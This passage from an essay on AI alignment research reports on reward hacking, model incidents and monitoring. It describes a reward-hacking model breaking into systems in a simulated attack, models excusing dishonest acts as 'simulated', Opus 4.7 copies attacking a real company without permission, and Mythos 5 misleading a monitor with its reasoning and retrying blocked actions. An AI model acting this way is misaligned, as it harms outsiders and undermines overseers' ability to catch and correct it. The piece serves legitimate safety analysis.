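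What a model learns in other training can also weaken the effects of alignment training. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning tasks encouraged cheating. They add that developers are rapidly expanding and changing these tasks, so the usual alignment data may not generalise as well as it used to.

Learning to exploit badly designed tasks, known as reward hacking, apparently made one AI model more willing to attack outsiders. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of a real attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The agent could get the answer to its security task only by breaking into other systems. None of the eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so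 in 38% of runs.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is also the main reason models differ so much in the sandbox tests, but it has not confirmed this. When it searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning, it found no single cause. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. In many of these episodes, a defect in the task made the intended solution unavailable. This rate still amounts to 250 episodes per million, some of which may have ended in a reward.

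For highly capable AI, flaws in the training tasks may matter more than the quality of the alignment data. An agent that learns to run companies will need training on long and complicated tasks, which are harder to check for flaws than programming exercises. If the number of flawed tasks grows with the amount of training, developers will need alignment methods that improve at the same rate just to keep the agent's behaviour from getting worse.

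### From one agent to many

All four security incidents involved agents working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. Businesses are likely to use many agents at once, which adds ways for agents to start behaving badly.

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistake. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs of the same exercise, and in all four the model mistook the same real company for its target. A team of people might have included someone who doubted that the company was part of the exercise. Adding more copies of Opus 4.7 would probably have added more attackers, unless one of them was assigned to check permission.

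Agents can also pick up bad ideas from each other. In the simulated attack on Hugging Face, other agents had left notes on a message board explaining how to carry it out. The ordinary Claude models did not act on the notes. That is reassuring, but this was only one scenario, and the crime was conspicuous. An agent might be much more willing to copy a small shortcut from another agent.

Developers increasingly rely on one model to monitor another, but the monitor can be misled by the reasoning it reads. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems uses Opus 4.8 to review other models' actions. When Anthropic gave it the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Unlike the deliberately hostile agents that Nöther and colleagues tested, Mythos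 5 misled its monitor without any apparent plan, by recording its own biased conclusions.

Other monitors did better. The one that screens actions in Anthropic's programming product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. But it would have blocked only 7% in the incident involving an unreleased research model, possibly because that run looked like a normal exercise. Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action, though it made no sophisticated attempt to defeat the monitor. Monitors that Anthropic had recently built to detect sandbox escapes caught all these behaviours reliably, so the monitoring, like the training, worked best against failures its designers had anticipated.

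### The same method on a stronger model

Comparing successive Claude models does not isolate the effect of any one method, because Anthropic changes the training each time. To test transfer directly, researchers would have to keep the method fixed and vary the model. They could train a small, a medium and a very large model on the three million tokens of advice, and compare each with an otherwise identical model trained without it. If the advice cut misbehaviour by the same factor in all three, that would be good evidence that the method does not depend on the model being weak.

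Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium models. They report that later and larger production models also improved, and that they have seen no sign of the methods becoming less effective. But they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, and they say stronger models may need different ones.

Such an experiment would also have to address where the advice comes from. Sonnet 4 wrote its own training examples, and people could read them and judge whether they were wise. A model that understands business or biology far better than its developers might need advice on dilemmas that the developers cannot assess. If that model wrote its own examples, as Sonnet 4 did, any error in its values could enter the training data without anyone being able to spot it.

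Developers already rely on transfer from earlier models when they argue that a new model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described only what had changed since its previous assessment. It accepted that greater capability had weakened some of its supporting claims but judged that its conclusions still held.

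thezvi agrees with that judgement for now, but worries that a company that works this way will keep dismissing each small change until the original argument no longer holds. The changes can add up quickly. If each of ten releases raised the chance of serious misbehaviour by a fifth, no single step would look alarming, but the tenth model would be about six times as dangerous as the one for which the company first made its case.
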